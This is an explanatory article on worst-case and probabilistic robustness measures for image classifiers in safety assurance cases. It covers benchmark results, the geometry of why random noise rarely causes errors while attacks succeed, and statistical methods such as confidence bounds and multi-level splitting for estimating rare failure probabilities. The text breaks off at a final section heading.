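# Worst-case and probabilistic measures of robustness in assurance claims for machine learning

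## What do worst-case and probabilistic robustness measure?

A classifier is a program that sorts inputs into a fixed set of categories. It may identify the type of road sign in a photograph, or mark a file as malicious or harmless. Modern classifiers learn from labelled examples, which does not guarantee that two almost identical inputs will get the same label. Work published in 2013 showed that a change too small for a person to notice can make an accurate image classifier give a wrong answer. An input altered in this way is an adversarial example, and a classifier is robust to the extent that such inputs do not exist or rarely occur.

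Worst-case robustness measures whether any allowed change to an input causes an error, while probabilistic robustness measures how often a random change causes one. Both serve as evidence in assurance cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe or secure enough for a stated use.

ISO/IEC's *Systems and software engineering*, the international standard for assurance cases, requires an assurance case to include a top-level claim, a systematic argument for it, and the evidence and explicit assumptions that support the argument. A claim is a statement that one can judge true or false. Adelard's *Claims, Arguments and Evidence (CAE)*, which describes a common notation for such arguments, gives the example that a system is adequately safe during its shutdown phase. Claims can also include numbers. A technical note that Rushby (2024) co-wrote on the Assurance 2.0 method mentions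 a probability of failure on demand below one in 10,000, a measure suited to systems that act only when needed.

Suppose a manufacturer claims that its classifier misreads fewer than one stop sign in 10,000. The evidence might be a test in which engineers added random noise to photographs of stop signs and counted the errors. The argument connects that test to the claim, and it must at least assume that the noise resembles what the car's camera produces on the road. The ISO/IEC standard requires a case to have these parts and connect them, but it doesn't set requirements for their quality. A case can therefore satisfy the standard while relying on a robustness figure that has little to do with the claim.

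### The two definitions

In this section, $x$ is an input, $y$ is its correct label, $f(x)$ is the classifier's answer and $\delta$ is a change to the input. If $x$ is an image, it is a list of pixel values, and $\delta$ is a list of small amounts to add to them. The perturbation set $\Delta$ contains every change that a claim allows for. For images, it usually limits how much any single pixel value may change. *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020), a public leaderboard of robust classifiers, uses a limit of 8/255 for small photographs, which means that no pixel value may change by more than 8 on a brightness scale from 0 to 255. The limit should be small enough that the correct label never changes.

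Worst-case robustness for one input is then

$$W(x,y)=\begin{cases}1 & \text{if } f(x+\delta)=y \text{ for every } \delta\in\Delta,\\ 0 & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

Probabilistic robustness needs one more ingredient, a perturbation distribution $\omega$ that assigns probabilities to the possible changes:

$$P(x,y)=\Pr_{\delta\sim\omega}\big[f(x+\delta)=y\big].$$

The failure probability is $1 - P$. The averages of $W$ and $P$ over a set of test inputs describe the classifier as a whole. The average of $W$ is the share of inputs for which $W = 1$, and the average of $P$ is the probability that the classifier answers correctly on a randomly chosen test input after a randomly chosen change.

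A toy example with four test images, each with 1,000 equally likely allowed changes, shows how the two measures differ. No change causes an error on the first image, one does on the second, ten do on the third, and 400 do on the fourth. $W$ is 1 for the first image and 0 for the other three, so the worst-case average is 25%. $P$ is 1, 0.999, 0.99 and 0.6, respectively, so the probabilistic average is just under 90%.

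Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) prove in *Non-Parametric Probabilistic Robustness* that the worst-case average can never exceed the probabilistic one for the same inputs. If no allowed change causes an error, a random allowed change cannot cause one either, and where $W$ is 0, $P$ cannot be lower. The proof assumes that $\omega$ never produces a change outside $\Delta$. Ordinary Gaussian noise has no upper limit, so the comparison is valid only if the noise is cut off at the edge of $\Delta$.

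$P$ and $W$ also require different methods. One estimates $P$ by drawing random changes and counting the errors, which is easy unless errors are very rare. Finding $W$ means searching $\Delta$ for a single bad change, and Croce and colleagues note that exact computation is intractable in general. In practice, researchers run an attack, an algorithm that looks for such a change. If it finds one, $W$ is 0. If it finds none, $W$ remains unknown. Robust accuracy, the share of test inputs still classified correctly after a stated attack, is therefore an upper bound on the true worst-case share. Certificates, each of which proves for one input that no change below some size alters the prediction, give a lower bound.

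Webb, Rainforth and colleagues (2018) gave the first formal treatment of the failure probability in *A Statistical Approach to Assessing Neural Network Robustness*. They wanted a more informative measure than verification, the attempt to prove that no violation exists, which returns only a yes or a no. A manufacturer of autonomous vehicles will almost certainly get a no, and still has to decide whether the network is good enough to deploy. A failure probability of exactly zero corresponds to a verified network. They acknowledge that when sampling finds no violation, the result is only a statistical estimate that none exists.

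### Four questions about one input

Zhao (2025), in *Probabilistic Robustness in Deep Learning*, separates four questions that go by the name of robustness:

- Does an adversarial example exist within the perturbation set?
- How large can the set grow before it contains one?
- Which adversarial example within the set raises the loss most?
- How probable is an adversarial example when the input changes at random?

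The first question is the definition of $W$. Answering the second question also answers the first for every size of set. If the nearest adversarial example to an image lies at 5/255, the image is worst-case robust at 4/255 but not at 8/255. The loss in the third question measures how wrong the classifier's answer is. Training is meant to reduce it, and most attacks work by increasing it. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye et al., 2019) gives the averaged versions of the second and third as two common definitions of robustness. Their results have different units, since one is a distance and the other a loss. Only the fourth question involves a perturbation distribution.

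Randomised smoothing replaces a classifier's single answer with a vote over many noisy copies of the input. As Zhao points out, its purpose is to certify a distance within which the vote cannot change, so it belongs to the second question. It is the usual source of confusion because it uses noise, but noise alone does not make a method's result an answer to the fourth question.

The term "probabilistic robustness" has also had a different meaning. *Robustness of Neural Networks* (Mangal, Nori and Orso, 2019) requires that when two inputs drawn from the distribution of real inputs are close together, the network's outputs on them are similarly close with high probability. This definition uses no labels and adds no noise to a fixed image. A claim that cites it is about how smoothly the network behaves, and a smooth network can still give wrong outputs.

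### What each figure depends on

*RoBIC* (2021), another benchmark for image classifiers, repeats the cliché that no two papers report the same statistics for the same attack, model and images. Some of the variation is due to carelessness, but much of it comes from choices that the word "robust" leaves open.

The perturbation set and the perturbation distribution have the most visible effect. In *PRBench*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) measured the probabilistic robustness of networks of one design (ResNet-18) on a standard collection of small photographs (CIFAR-10). One network had ordinary training, and another had adversarial training, which feeds the network adversarial examples as it learns. The columns give the radius, which is the most any pixel value may change on a scale from 0 to 1.

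| Training and noise | 0.03 | 0.08 | 0.10 | 0.12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, uniform noise | 97.64% | 76.19% | 61.65% | 47.07% |
| Ordinary, Gaussian noise | 96.16% | 61.88% | 44.20% | 30.60% |
| Ordinary, Laplace noise | 96.04% | 60.98% | 43.24% | 29.79% |
| Adversarial, uniform noise | 99.63% | 97.89% | 96.59% | 94.85% |
| Adversarial, Gaussian noise | 99.48% | 96.68% | 94.50% | 91.54% |

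The first three rows describe one network, whose probabilistic robustness is 98% or 30% depending on the noise used to test it. Worst-case figures likewise depend on the radius. When Wang, Zhang and colleagues attacked their own ResNet-18 at radii of 4/255, 8/255 and 16/255, the share of images that withstood the attack fell from 34.91% to 6.33% and then to 0.05%.

Worst-case robustness doesn't require a perturbation distribution, which is an advantage because people rarely know the right one. Uniform and Gaussian noise are conventional choices, but real noise may depend on the image, for instance when a sensor is noisier in dark regions or an object's speed determines the amount of blur. In the literature, the assessor has to justify a distribution for each application, which Wang, Zhang and colleagues think is often infeasible.

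An average over test inputs describes the system in use only if those inputs occur about as often in the test as they do in service. Reliability engineers call the frequencies in service the operational profile. An average also doesn't show how failures are distributed across inputs. A classifier has a probabilistic robustness of 99% if it fails on 1% of random changes to every input, but also if it always fails on 1% of inputs and never on the others. In *Statistically Robust Neural Network Classification*, Wang, Webb and Rainforth (2019) raise the same problem for the worst-case average, using a hypothetical disease scanner. A network might resist every small change on 80% of scans but be easily fooled by random noise on the rest. They would prefer a network that withstands 95% of random changes overall, even if it is worst-case robust on many fewer scans. That seems right if the changes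 are noise from imaging equipment, but it would not be if a deliberate attacker chose them.

Wang, Webb and Rainforth distinguish three meanings of "error": the classifier's answer on the changed input differs from its answer on the original, from the original's true label, or from the changed input's own true label. The formulas above use the second. Zhao uses the first, under which a classifier that gives the same wrong answer to every input makes no errors. The third can rarely be measured, because nobody has labelled the changed inputs. *Adversarial Risk and Robustness* (2018) notes that the first and third coincide when the changed image still looks the same to a person and the classifier was right about the original.

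The two figures also use different denominators, which is easy to miss. Zhang, Wang and colleagues count all test inputs for the worst-case figure, but for the probabilistic figure they count only the inputs that the network classified correctly before any noise. This is reasonable, because a network that keeps giving a wrong answer under noise is not robust in any useful sense. But the ordinary network in the table classifies 94.85% of unchanged images correctly, and the adversarially trained one only 83.83%. If every image that a network misclassified without noise counts as a failure, the order reverses at radius 0.03 under uniform noise, where the ordinary network scores about 92.6% and the adversarially trained one about 83.5%. (Noise sometimes turns a wrong answer into a right one, so the true figures may be slightly higher.) At radius 0.12, the adversarially trained network scores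 higher with either denominator, by about 80% to 45%.

Zhang, Wang and colleagues conclude that adversarial training improves probabilistic robustness "for free", but their results also show lower accuracy on unchanged images. An assurance case that quoted only the 99.63% would omit that loss. Conventions can also differ between papers that share authors. Wang, Zhang and colleagues, five of whom also wrote *PRBench*, count only correctly classified inputs for the worst-case figure as well.

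*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) gives an example of a complete claim: 90% accuracy when no pixel changes by more than 0.031 and the attacker has full access to the model. This is much better than "90% robust", but it still doesn't specify the test data or which inputs the 90% is a percentage of.

### Where a probability can enter

A robustness claim may involve probabilities from six sources, and most misreadings come from taking one for another.

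- The random change to the input. This is the only probability in $P(x,y)$. It describes noise, and an attacker who searches for a bad change is not sampling from it.
- The choice of test input. The adversarially trained network in the table has a robust accuracy of 46% against AutoAttack, a standard sequence of four attacks. That is a share of images. It does not mean that an attacker has a 54% chance against each image, since on most images the attack would succeed every time or fail every time.
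- The classifier's own randomness. Some classifiers add fresh noise whenever they run and may give two answers to the same input. Croce and colleagues excluded them from their leaderboard, partly because the definition of robust accuracy itself changes for such models.
- The attack's randomness. Many attacks start from a random point, so two runs can produce slightly different scores. The worst case they look for is a fixed fact about the classifier, and random starts do not turn the score into a probabilistic robustness.
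- Statistical confidence. A confidence level is how often a procedure yields a correct bound over repeated use. A 99.9% confidence level says nothing about whether the system fails one time in ten or one time in a billion. Carlini and colleagues calculate that a million random trials have just under a 0.1% chance of exposing a failure that occurs once in a billion.
- Whether anyone attacks at all. This depends on people and their incentives. Carlini and colleagues remark that the attacker who alters road signs to fool self-driving cars, a favourite of the literature, may have little financial reason to do it. No test on the classifier measures that probability, and neither $W$ nor $P$ contains it.

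## How can a model almost never fail by chance and always fail under attack?

In *PRBench*, the network with ordinary training classified correctly under 97.64% of random changes at radius 0.03, but it classified no images correctly under AutoAttack. The results differ so much because a photograph consists of thousands of numbers. A random change pushes these numbers in unrelated directions, so most of its effect on the answer cancels out, while an attacker can push each number in the direction that does harm. The same effect appears in a classifier simple enough to work out by hand.

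### One flat boundary

An input with $d$ values is a point in a space with $d$ dimensions. A colour photograph of 32 by 32 pixels has three values per pixel, so $d$ is 3,072. A classifier divides this space into regions, one or more for each answer, and the surface between two regions is the decision boundary. A linear classifier multiplies each value by a fixed weight, adds the results and compares the total with a threshold, so its boundary is flat.

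Suppose that a flat boundary lies at distance $r$ from the input $x$. Distance here means ordinary straight-line length, the square root of the sum of the squared changes. Let $u$ be the direction that leads straight from $x$ to the boundary, written as a list of $d$ numbers with total length 1. A change $\delta$ causes an error exactly when it moves the input further than $r$ in that direction, that is, when

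$$u\cdot\delta = u_1\delta_1 + u_2\delta_2 + \dots + u_d\delta_d > r.$$

Movement in any other direction makes no difference.

Now let $\delta$ be Gaussian noise with standard deviation $\sigma$, drawn independently for each value. A weighted sum of independent Gaussian variables is also Gaussian. The variance of this one is $\sigma^2(u_1^2+\dots+u_d^2)$, which is just $\sigma^2$ because $u$ has length 1. The failure probability is therefore

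$$\Pr[u\cdot\delta > r] = \Phi(-r/\sigma),$$

where $\Phi(t)$ is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below $t$.

The dimension $d$ doesn't appear in this formula, but the typical length of the noise is about $\sigma\sqrt{d}$, so $\sigma$ has to shrink as $d$ grows to keep that length at 1. The table shows the effect for a boundary at distance 0.5.

| Input values ($d$) | Noise per value ($\sigma$) | $r/\sigma$ | Failure probability |
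|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.577 | 0.87 | 19% |
| 100 | 0.1 | 5 | 3 in 10 million |
| 3,072 | 0.018 | 27.7 | about $2\times10^{-169}$ |

In all three rows, an attacker who knows $u$ can cause an error every time with a change only slightly longer than 0.5, about half the length of typical noise. With 3,072 values, noise of length 1 typically moves the input only 0.018 towards or away from the boundary, and it would have to move the input almost 28 times as far to cause an error. Nobody will ever see such a failure by drawing random samples, and estimating even much larger failure probabilities requires special methods.

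The last row uses a realistic amount of noise. Uniform noise within a radius of 8/255, which *PRBench* rounds to 0.03, has a standard deviation of 0.018 per value and a typical length of 1.0.

### The square root of the dimension

One can also ask how much longer than an attack the noise has to be before it does any damage. Fawzi, Fawzi and Frossard (2015), in *Analysis of classifiers' robustness to adversarial perturbations*, proved that for linear classifiers with two classes the answer is proportional to $\sqrt{d}$. They drew the noise uniformly from a sphere around the input, so that every random change has the same length, and they allowed a small failure rate $\varepsilon$. The noise tolerance of an input is then the greatest length at which no more than a share $\varepsilon$ of the random changes alters the classifier's answer. If $N$ is the average noise tolerance over all inputs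 and $A$ is their average distance to the boundary, then for any $\varepsilon$ below 1/12

$$\frac{\sqrt{d}}{\sqrt{2\ln(2/\varepsilon)}} \;\le\; \frac{N}{A} \;\le\; \frac{\sqrt{d}}{\sqrt{1-12\varepsilon}}.$$

For 3,072 values and a failure rate of 1%, the ratio lies between 17 and 59. The Gaussian formula above gives 24.

In one test, a linear classifier distinguished handwritten fours from fives in images of 784 values. The smallest change that altered its answer had an average length of 0.08. Random noise had to be 12 times as long, 0.97 on average, to alter the answer 1% of the time. The Gaussian formula also predicts a ratio of 12.

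The theorem requires some tolerance for failure. If $\varepsilon$ is zero, $N$ equals $A$, because noise slightly longer than $r$ can cross the boundary, however rarely. But the advantage of random noise shrinks very slowly as $\varepsilon$ falls. At one failure in a million, noise can still be at least ten times as long as the shortest successful attack.

Neural networks don't have flat boundaries. In *Robustness of classifiers* (2016), Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard extended the result to curved boundaries, as long as the curvature multiplied by the distance to the boundary is small. This condition becomes stricter as the dimension grows. They considered curvature too difficult to estimate in high dimensions, so they plotted two-dimensional slices through the boundaries of three networks. In these slices, the boundaries looked nearly flat except where several classes met.

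They also considered an attacker who can only search a randomly chosen subspace with $m$ of the $d$ dimensions. This attacker needs a change about $\sqrt{d/m}$ times as long as the shortest one that works in the whole space. With 1% of the dimensions, the change is ten times as long, which may still be too small to notice in a photograph. Their experiments used three network designs on collections of digits, small photographs and large photographs, with 1,000 images for each estimate. For subspaces from the whole space down to 1% of it, the measured lengths averaged between 1.00 and 1.10 times the predicted ones. This is better evidence for the theory than the slices are, although it doesn't test pure noise, where $m$ is 1. The results also mean an attacker can do far better than chance without knowing the exact direction.

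So far, length has meant straight-line distance, but most image benchmarks limit the change to each pixel. Franceschi, Fawzi and Fawzi (2018), in *Robustness of classifiers to uniform $\ell_p$ and Gaussian noise*, showed that the gap is typically of the same order for this kind of noise. For example, if a linear classifier gives all 3,072 values equal weight and each value can change by at most one unit, an attacker can raise every value by the full unit and shift the total by 3,072. Independent uniform noise raises some values and lowers others, and the standard deviation of the total is only 32.

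The gap depends on the classifier using many input values. If it uses only one, random noise and an attacker can each do little more than push that value up or down, and the ratio falls to about 1. Franceschi and colleagues' formula for correlated Gaussian noise also gives a smaller gap when the noise varies most in the direction that the classifier relies on. The factor of $\sqrt{d}$ is therefore expected for a typical direction and independent noise, but it isn't guaranteed for every system.

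### From errors in noise to adversarial examples

The half-space formula also works in reverse. If one knows how often noise causes an error, one can solve for the distance to the boundary:

$$r = -\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(\mu),$$

where $\mu$ is the error rate in noise and $\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of $\Phi$. Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, used this to argue that adversarial examples should not surprise anyone. With $\sigma$ = 0.1 and an error rate of 1%, the nearest error lies at distance 0.23, while typical noise on a small photograph has a length of 5.54.

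Cutting the error rate ten-thousandfold, to one in a million, only doubles the distance, to 0.48. A distance of 1 would require an error rate below $10^{-23}$, which no one could confirm by testing the classifier on noisy images.

This calculation assumes a flat boundary, but a related theorem, the Gaussian isoperimetric inequality, applies to a set of errors of any shape. Take an image, add Gaussian noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ many times, and suppose that a share $\mu$ of the noisy copies, less than half, are errors. The median distance from a noisy copy to the nearest error is then at most $-\sigma\Phi^{-1}(\mu)$, the same expression as before. The median distance equals this bound when the errors fill everything on one side of a flat boundary, so for a given error rate in noise, no other shape puts the errors farther from the typical noisy copy.

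The theorem bounds the distance to an error from the noisy copies, but not from the clean image. Suppose, as an artificial example, that a classifier is right about everything within 5.7 of a clean photograph and wrong about everything beyond. With $\sigma$ = 0.1, about 1% of noisy copies are misclassified, and the median noisy copy is only about 0.16 from an error, as the theorem requires. But the clean photograph is 5.7 from the nearest error. An error rate in noise therefore implies that the clean image has a nearby adversarial example only if the boundary is roughly flat, which has to be checked by experiment.

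Ford and colleagues checked the flat-boundary formula for networks trained on CIFAR-10, the collection of small photographs used in *PRBench*, and on ImageNet, a collection of larger ones. For each test image they found the noise level that caused a 1% error rate. They then searched for the nearest error with projected gradient descent (PGD), an attack that changes the input in small steps, each chosen to raise the loss, while staying inside the perturbation set. Most test images lay close to the line the formula predicts. The network with adversarial training deviated most, and its nearest errors were further away than predicted.

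The formula fits well on average but can fit poorly for a single image. For example, an ImageNet network labelled 0.1% of the noisy copies of a panda photograph as a miniature poodle. The formula predicted a poodle error at distance 0.246, and an attack aimed at that label found one at 0.189. An attack that accepted any wrong label found an error at 0.024, about a tenth of the predicted poodle distance. A handwritten-digit network was a more general exception. Adversarial training made it more resistant to small attacks but not to noise, which Ford and colleagues attribute to a boundary that is not close to flat.

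They also estimated the median distance from noisy copies of each test image to the nearest error, using 1,000 copies per image. All five networks they examined came close to the isoperimetric limit, so these networks could not have resisted small attacks on noisy images much better without also making fewer errors in noise. However, a distance found with PGD is only an upper bound on the true distance, so the networks might be somewhat further from the limit than they appear in the plots.

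If a model's error rate were zero, the isoperimetric bound would permit any distance, but the model could still fail under attack. In *Classifier-independent Lower-Bounds for Adversarial Robustness*, Dohmatob (2020) derives limits on robustness that apply to every classifier, including one that makes no errors on unchanged inputs. These limits depend on how close together the classes are. If an attacker can move typical members of two classes to the same point, no classifier can classify both correctly.

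### What training improves

Zhang and colleagues compared 13 training methods using 229 models across seven datasets and ten network designs. Their results for ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 show the gap between the two measures most clearly. The noise in the third column is uniform with a radius of 0.03.

| Training | Accuracy on unchanged images | Probabilistic robustness | Robust accuracy (AutoAttack) |
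|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 94.85% | 97.64% | 0.0% |
| With uniform noise | 94.17% | 99.12% | 0.0% |
| Adversarial (PGD) | 83.83% | 99.63% | 46.34% |
| Adversarial, aimed at probabilistic robustness | 86.35% | 99.68% | 44.01% |

The last two columns have different denominators, because robust accuracy is a share of all images and the error rate under random noise is a share of the images that the network classified correctly without noise. The network with PGD training classifies 46.34% of all images correctly under AutoAttack, which is about 55% of the images it classified correctly without noise. Among those images, random noise causes an error 0.37% of the time, and AutoAttack succeeds on about 45%. For the first two networks, AutoAttack succeeds on every image they originally classified correctly.

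Zhang and colleagues write that probabilistic robustness comes "for free" because adversarial training improves it without being designed to. Adversarial training outperforms methods that train on random noise, and its advantage grows with the radius. At a radius of 0.12, four times the training radius, the PGD network scored 94.85%, against 70.48% for the network trained on uniform noise. But adversarial training also reduced accuracy on unchanged images, and each pass through the training data took 30 seconds instead of 3.

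The flat-boundary formula suggests why adversarial training also reduces errors in noise. If it moves a boundary from two standard deviations away to four, the failure probability in noise drops from 2.3% to 0.003%, making errors about 700 times rarer. For the same reason, reducing errors in noise need not protect a network against attack. A method can achieve that 700-fold reduction by doubling the distance to the boundary, but an attacker then needs a change only twice as long. If the original distance was a small fraction of the change the attacker is allowed, the network still fails every time.

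Training on noise also has a practical limit. The method in the second row draws one random change for each image in each pass through the data. With 50,000 training images and 100 passes, the network trains on five million noisy images, which will probably not include an error that occurs once in a billion random changes. Training can still move the boundary away from nearby images, since the loss also penalises correct answers given with low confidence. But the method doesn't search for the rare directions an attacker would use.

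Drawing more samples didn't solve this. Another method in the benchmark draws 20 random changes per image and concentrates on the ones with the highest loss. The resulting network had a robust accuracy of 33.45% against PGD with 20 steps, but 0.0% against the C&W attack. Robustness seems to depend on whether training searches for errors. The method in the last row, from *Adversarial Training for Probabilistic Robustness* (2025), is meant to reduce errors under noise, but it runs PGD from several starting points and trains on the adversarial example with the largest region of errors around it. It improved both measures but took 160 seconds per pass. Zhang and colleagues suggest that there may be little practical need for separate methods to improve probabilistic robustness.

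Ford and colleagues, by contrast, found that training on Gaussian noise moderately improved resistance to attack. Their noise was much stronger, with a standard deviation of up to 0.4 per value, compared with about 0.018 for uniform noise within 8/255. They also measured the distance to the nearest error, which can show a small improvement. Robust accuracy at a fixed radius can stay at zero while the boundary moves outwards, because it counts an image as a failure whether the nearest error is just inside the radius or almost at the image itself. The two findings are compatible, and both imply that noise training would have to be very effective to change the outcome of an attack.

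### Chance is not always independent noise

The claim that these networks rarely fail by chance has been shown only for noise that changes each value independently. Many accidental changes alter values together, as when fog lightens a whole region of an image or low contrast pulls all of its values closer to each other. These changes have few independent parts, and they may happen to push an input towards the boundary.

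Ford and colleagues tested networks on a benchmark with 15 kinds of accidental corruption. Adversarial training worked very well against noise and helped more with blur than training on Gaussian noise did, but it made some results much worse. Under the most severe loss of contrast, the adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network classified about 55% of images correctly, compared with about 85% for the network with ordinary training. The results for fog were similar. The probabilistic robustness that adversarial training provides as a side effect is therefore specific to the perturbation distribution, and a manufacturer that cites it for a road vehicle would still need separate evidence about weather.

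In their most striking case, an ImageNet network trained with Gaussian noise correctly classified about 57% of images when the researchers added severe noise in memory. It correctly classified only about 10% of the benchmark's published copies of such images, which had been JPEG-compressed. People could barely tell the two versions apart. Nobody had designed the compression to fool the network, yet it caused errors on most of the images the network would otherwise have classified correctly.

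## How is a failure probability estimated when failures are very rare?

The simplest way to estimate a failure probability is plain sampling, which means drawing $n$ random changes and dividing the number of errors by $n$. It requires no knowledge of the classifier's internals and works well when errors are common. The network with ordinary training in the previous section failed on about 2.4% of random changes at radius 0.03. At that rate, 10,000 draws would produce about 240 errors, and the standard error would be about 6% of the estimate.

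When a failure probability $p$ is estimated from $n$ random draws, the standard error is $\sqrt{(1-p)/(np)}$ times $p$. As Bai, Huang and colleagues (2020) note in *Rare-Event Simulation for Neural Network and Random Forest Predictors*, the number of draws needed for a given relative error therefore grows roughly in proportion to $1/p$. Estimating a probability of one in a million with a standard error of 10% of its value takes about 100 million draws.

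Tit, Furon and Rousset (2023), in *Gradient-Informed Neural Network Statistical Robustness Estimation*, point out that the average failure probability over many test inputs is usually large enough to estimate by plain sampling, because a few fragile inputs contribute most of the errors. Estimation is harder for a single input, whose failure probability can be many orders of magnitude smaller.

### What a clean test can support

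Suppose that $n$ random changes produce no errors. If the failure probability is $p$, the chance of this happening is $(1-p)^n$. The 95% upper bound is the value of $p$ at which that chance falls to 5%:

$$p_{\text{upper}} = 1-0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

The 3 in the approximation $3/n$ comes from $-\ln 0.05 = 2.996$. After 100 clean trials, the exact 95% upper bound on the failure probability is 2.95% and the approximation gives 3%. The gap shrinks as $n$ grows. Supporting a claim of at most one failure in a million at the same confidence level takes 2,995,731 clean trials.

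Raising the confidence level requires relatively few extra trials. At 99.9% confidence the rule becomes $6.9/n$, so the same claim needs 6.9 million trials without a failure. Making the claimed probability ten times smaller always takes ten times as many trials.

The rule assumes that the tester fixed $n$ in advance and reports every run. A tester who discards any run with a failure and starts again will eventually get a run without one. If the true failure probability is one in a million, a run of 3 million trials has a 5% chance of producing no failures, and ten such runs have a 40% chance of including at least one with no failures. A tester who decides in advance to allow one failure needs about 4.7 million trials to support the same claim.

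The trials also have to be independent draws of whatever the claim is about. Three thousand photographs of stop signs with 1,000 noisy copies each make 3 million trials, but only 3,000 of them involve a new photograph. If a classifier always failed on one kind of photograph, which makes up one in 10,000, and never failed on the rest, this test would find no failures 74% of the time, even though the failure probability would be 100 times the claimed one in a million.

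Researchers often use general-purpose inequalities instead of the exact bound because the inequalities also cover tests with some failures. Under Hoeffding's inequality, the chance that the true failure probability exceeds the measured failure rate by $t$ or more is at most $e^{-2nt^2}$. Because the inequality holds for any average of independent values between 0 and 1, it requires far more trials than necessary when failures are rare. The table gives the number of trials without failures that each bound requires at 95% confidence.

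| Claimed failure probability | Exact bound | Hoeffding's inequality |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 299 | 14,979 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 29,956 | 150 million |
| 1 in 1 million | 2,995,731 | 1.5 trillion |

Chernoff bounds do much better because they account for how little the count of a rare event varies. One common form limits the chance of seeing $(1-\delta)np$ errors or fewer to $e^{-\delta^2np/2}$. With no errors, $\delta$ is 1, and the bound requires about $6/p$ clean trials, twice the exact number. Baluta, Chua and colleagues (2020), in *Scalable Quantitative Verification For Deep Neural Networks*, combined Chernoff bounds with plain sampling in a tool called PROVERO. It tests the "adversarial density", the share of inputs around a given input that are adversarial examples. This share is the failure probability under uniform noise. They report that PROVERO handles large networks within an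 hour and gives high-confidence answers in cases where proof-based verifiers give none.

*PRoA* (2022) uses an adaptive version of Hoeffding's inequality to test robustness to changes such as rotations and shifts of the image. "Adaptive" means that the bound holds at every sample size at once, so the tester can check the results after each batch and stop as soon as they are clear without invalidating the bound. The adaptive bound is somewhat wider than the ordinary one. The algorithm reports that the required robustness holds, that it does not hold, or that the result is inconclusive. Hoeffding's inequality is adequate for testing whether fewer than 5% of random changes cause an error, which takes 600 clean trials, but it is useless for a threshold of one in a million.

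Even with the exact bound, running time limits how small a failure probability can be tested. Webb and colleagues needed about an hour for 5 million draws on a network with two million parameters. At that speed, if no draw fails, bounding the failure probability at one in a million takes 36 minutes per photograph, and bounding it at one in a billion takes 25 days.

### Splitting a rare event into common ones

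Webb and colleagues avoided the need for so many samples by using adaptive multi-level splitting, which builds on a technique that Kahn and Harris published in 1951 for estimating particle transmission. The method expresses one very small probability as a product of larger ones, each of which can be estimated from a modest number of samples.

Splitting requires a score that shows how close an input is to an error. Let $z_j(x)$ be the network's output for category $j$, and let $c$ be its answer on the unchanged input. The score is

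$$s(x)=\max_{j\neq c} z_j(x)-z_c(x),$$

the lead of the strongest wrong answer. It is negative while the network keeps its answer and reaches 0 when the answer changes. For rising levels $L_1 < L_2 < \dots < L_K = 0$, the failure probability is

$$\Pr[s\ge 0]=\Pr[s\ge L_1]\times\Pr[s\ge L_2 \mid s\ge L_1]\times\dots\times\Pr[s\ge 0\mid s\ge L_{K-1}].$$

The algorithm chooses the levels as it goes:

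1. Draw $N$ random changes from the perturbation distribution and compute the score of each changed input.
2. Set the next level at the score that only a share $\rho$ of the samples reach, or at 0 if that score is positive.
3. Record the share of samples at or above the level.
4. Discard the samples below the level, and refill the set to $N$ by copying randomly chosen survivors.
5. Move each sample with $M$ Metropolis–Hastings steps. Each step proposes a small random move and rejects it if the score would drop below the level. Otherwise it accepts the move with a probability calculated to keep the samples in the right proportions. For uniform noise, this means accepting every move that stays inside the perturbation set.
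6. Return to step 2 with the new samples, and stop once the level is 0. The product of the recorded shares is the estimate.

Step 5 matters because the copies from step 4 are identical and add no new information. Moving them spreads them over the region above the current level, so the next share is estimated from points across that region rather than from a handful of repeated points.

Here is an invented run with $N$ = 1,000, $M$ = 100 and $\rho$ = 0.1.

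| Round | Level | Samples at or above it | Running product |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −9.1 | 100 | 0.1 |
| 2 | −6.8 | 100 | 0.01 |
| 3 | −4.6 | 100 | 0.001 |
| 4 | −2.7 | 100 | 0.0001 |
| 5 | −1.1 | 100 | 0.00001 |
| 6 | 0 | 400 | 0.000004 |

In round 6, the hundredth-highest score is positive, so the level stops at 0, and 400 of the 1,000 samples are errors. The estimate is $0.1^5\times0.4$, or 4 in a million. The run uses the network about 500,000 times, and the same number of plain draws would produce two errors on average, so splitting has little advantage at this probability. Each further tenfold drop in the probability adds only one round. If the probability were 4 in a trillion, splitting would use the network about 1.1 million times, while plain sampling would need 250 billion draws to expect a single error.

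If no allowed change causes an error, the level never reaches 0 and the algorithm runs forever. Webb and colleagues therefore made the algorithm stop and return zero once the running product falls below a threshold, $P_{\min}$. In one of their experiments, $P_{\min}$ was $e^{-250}$, or about $10^{-109}$.

### How well splitting matched known answers

Webb and colleagues first tested the method on a network small enough for formal verification to settle every case. The network takes six inputs describing the paths of two cars and predicts whether they will collide. The benchmark contains 500 properties that the network should satisfy, and verifiers had established that 172 of them can be violated and the other 328 cannot. With $N$ = 10,000, $M$ = 1,000 and $\rho$ = 0.1, splitting found a violation for all 172 and returned an estimate of zero for all 328.

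Plain sampling with 10 billion draws also returned zero for the 328 properties, but it missed violations in 8 of the 172. It took about three minutes per property, compared with about three seconds for a typical splitting run. The 8 misses are consistent with the sampling bound, because 10 billion draws without a violation support only the claim that the violation probability is at most 3 in 10 billion, and the true probability can be lower than that without being zero.

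These results show that splitting can detect rare violations. There is less evidence that it estimates their probability accurately, because verifiers do not calculate a probability to compare against. Webb and colleagues could compare the values accurately only for properties with a failure probability above about 3 in 10 million, where plain sampling is reliable. For those properties, splitting and plain sampling agreed closely when $\rho$ was 0.1. Larger values of $\rho$ biased the estimates for the rarer events, and a larger $M$ reduced this bias but did not remove it.

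The same limit applies to their larger networks. For two networks with 256 units in each of two hidden layers, they varied the radius of the noise and compared splitting with 5 billion plain draws wherever errors were common enough. The estimates matched there and continued as a smooth curve into the range that plain sampling could not reach. For the network with two million parameters, they could run only 5 million plain draws, so they could check the estimates only down to probabilities of about one in a million. The agreement is encouraging, but the curve could be smooth and still wrong, and most of the interesting values lie in the range that was not checked.

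### Testing a threshold with fewer runs

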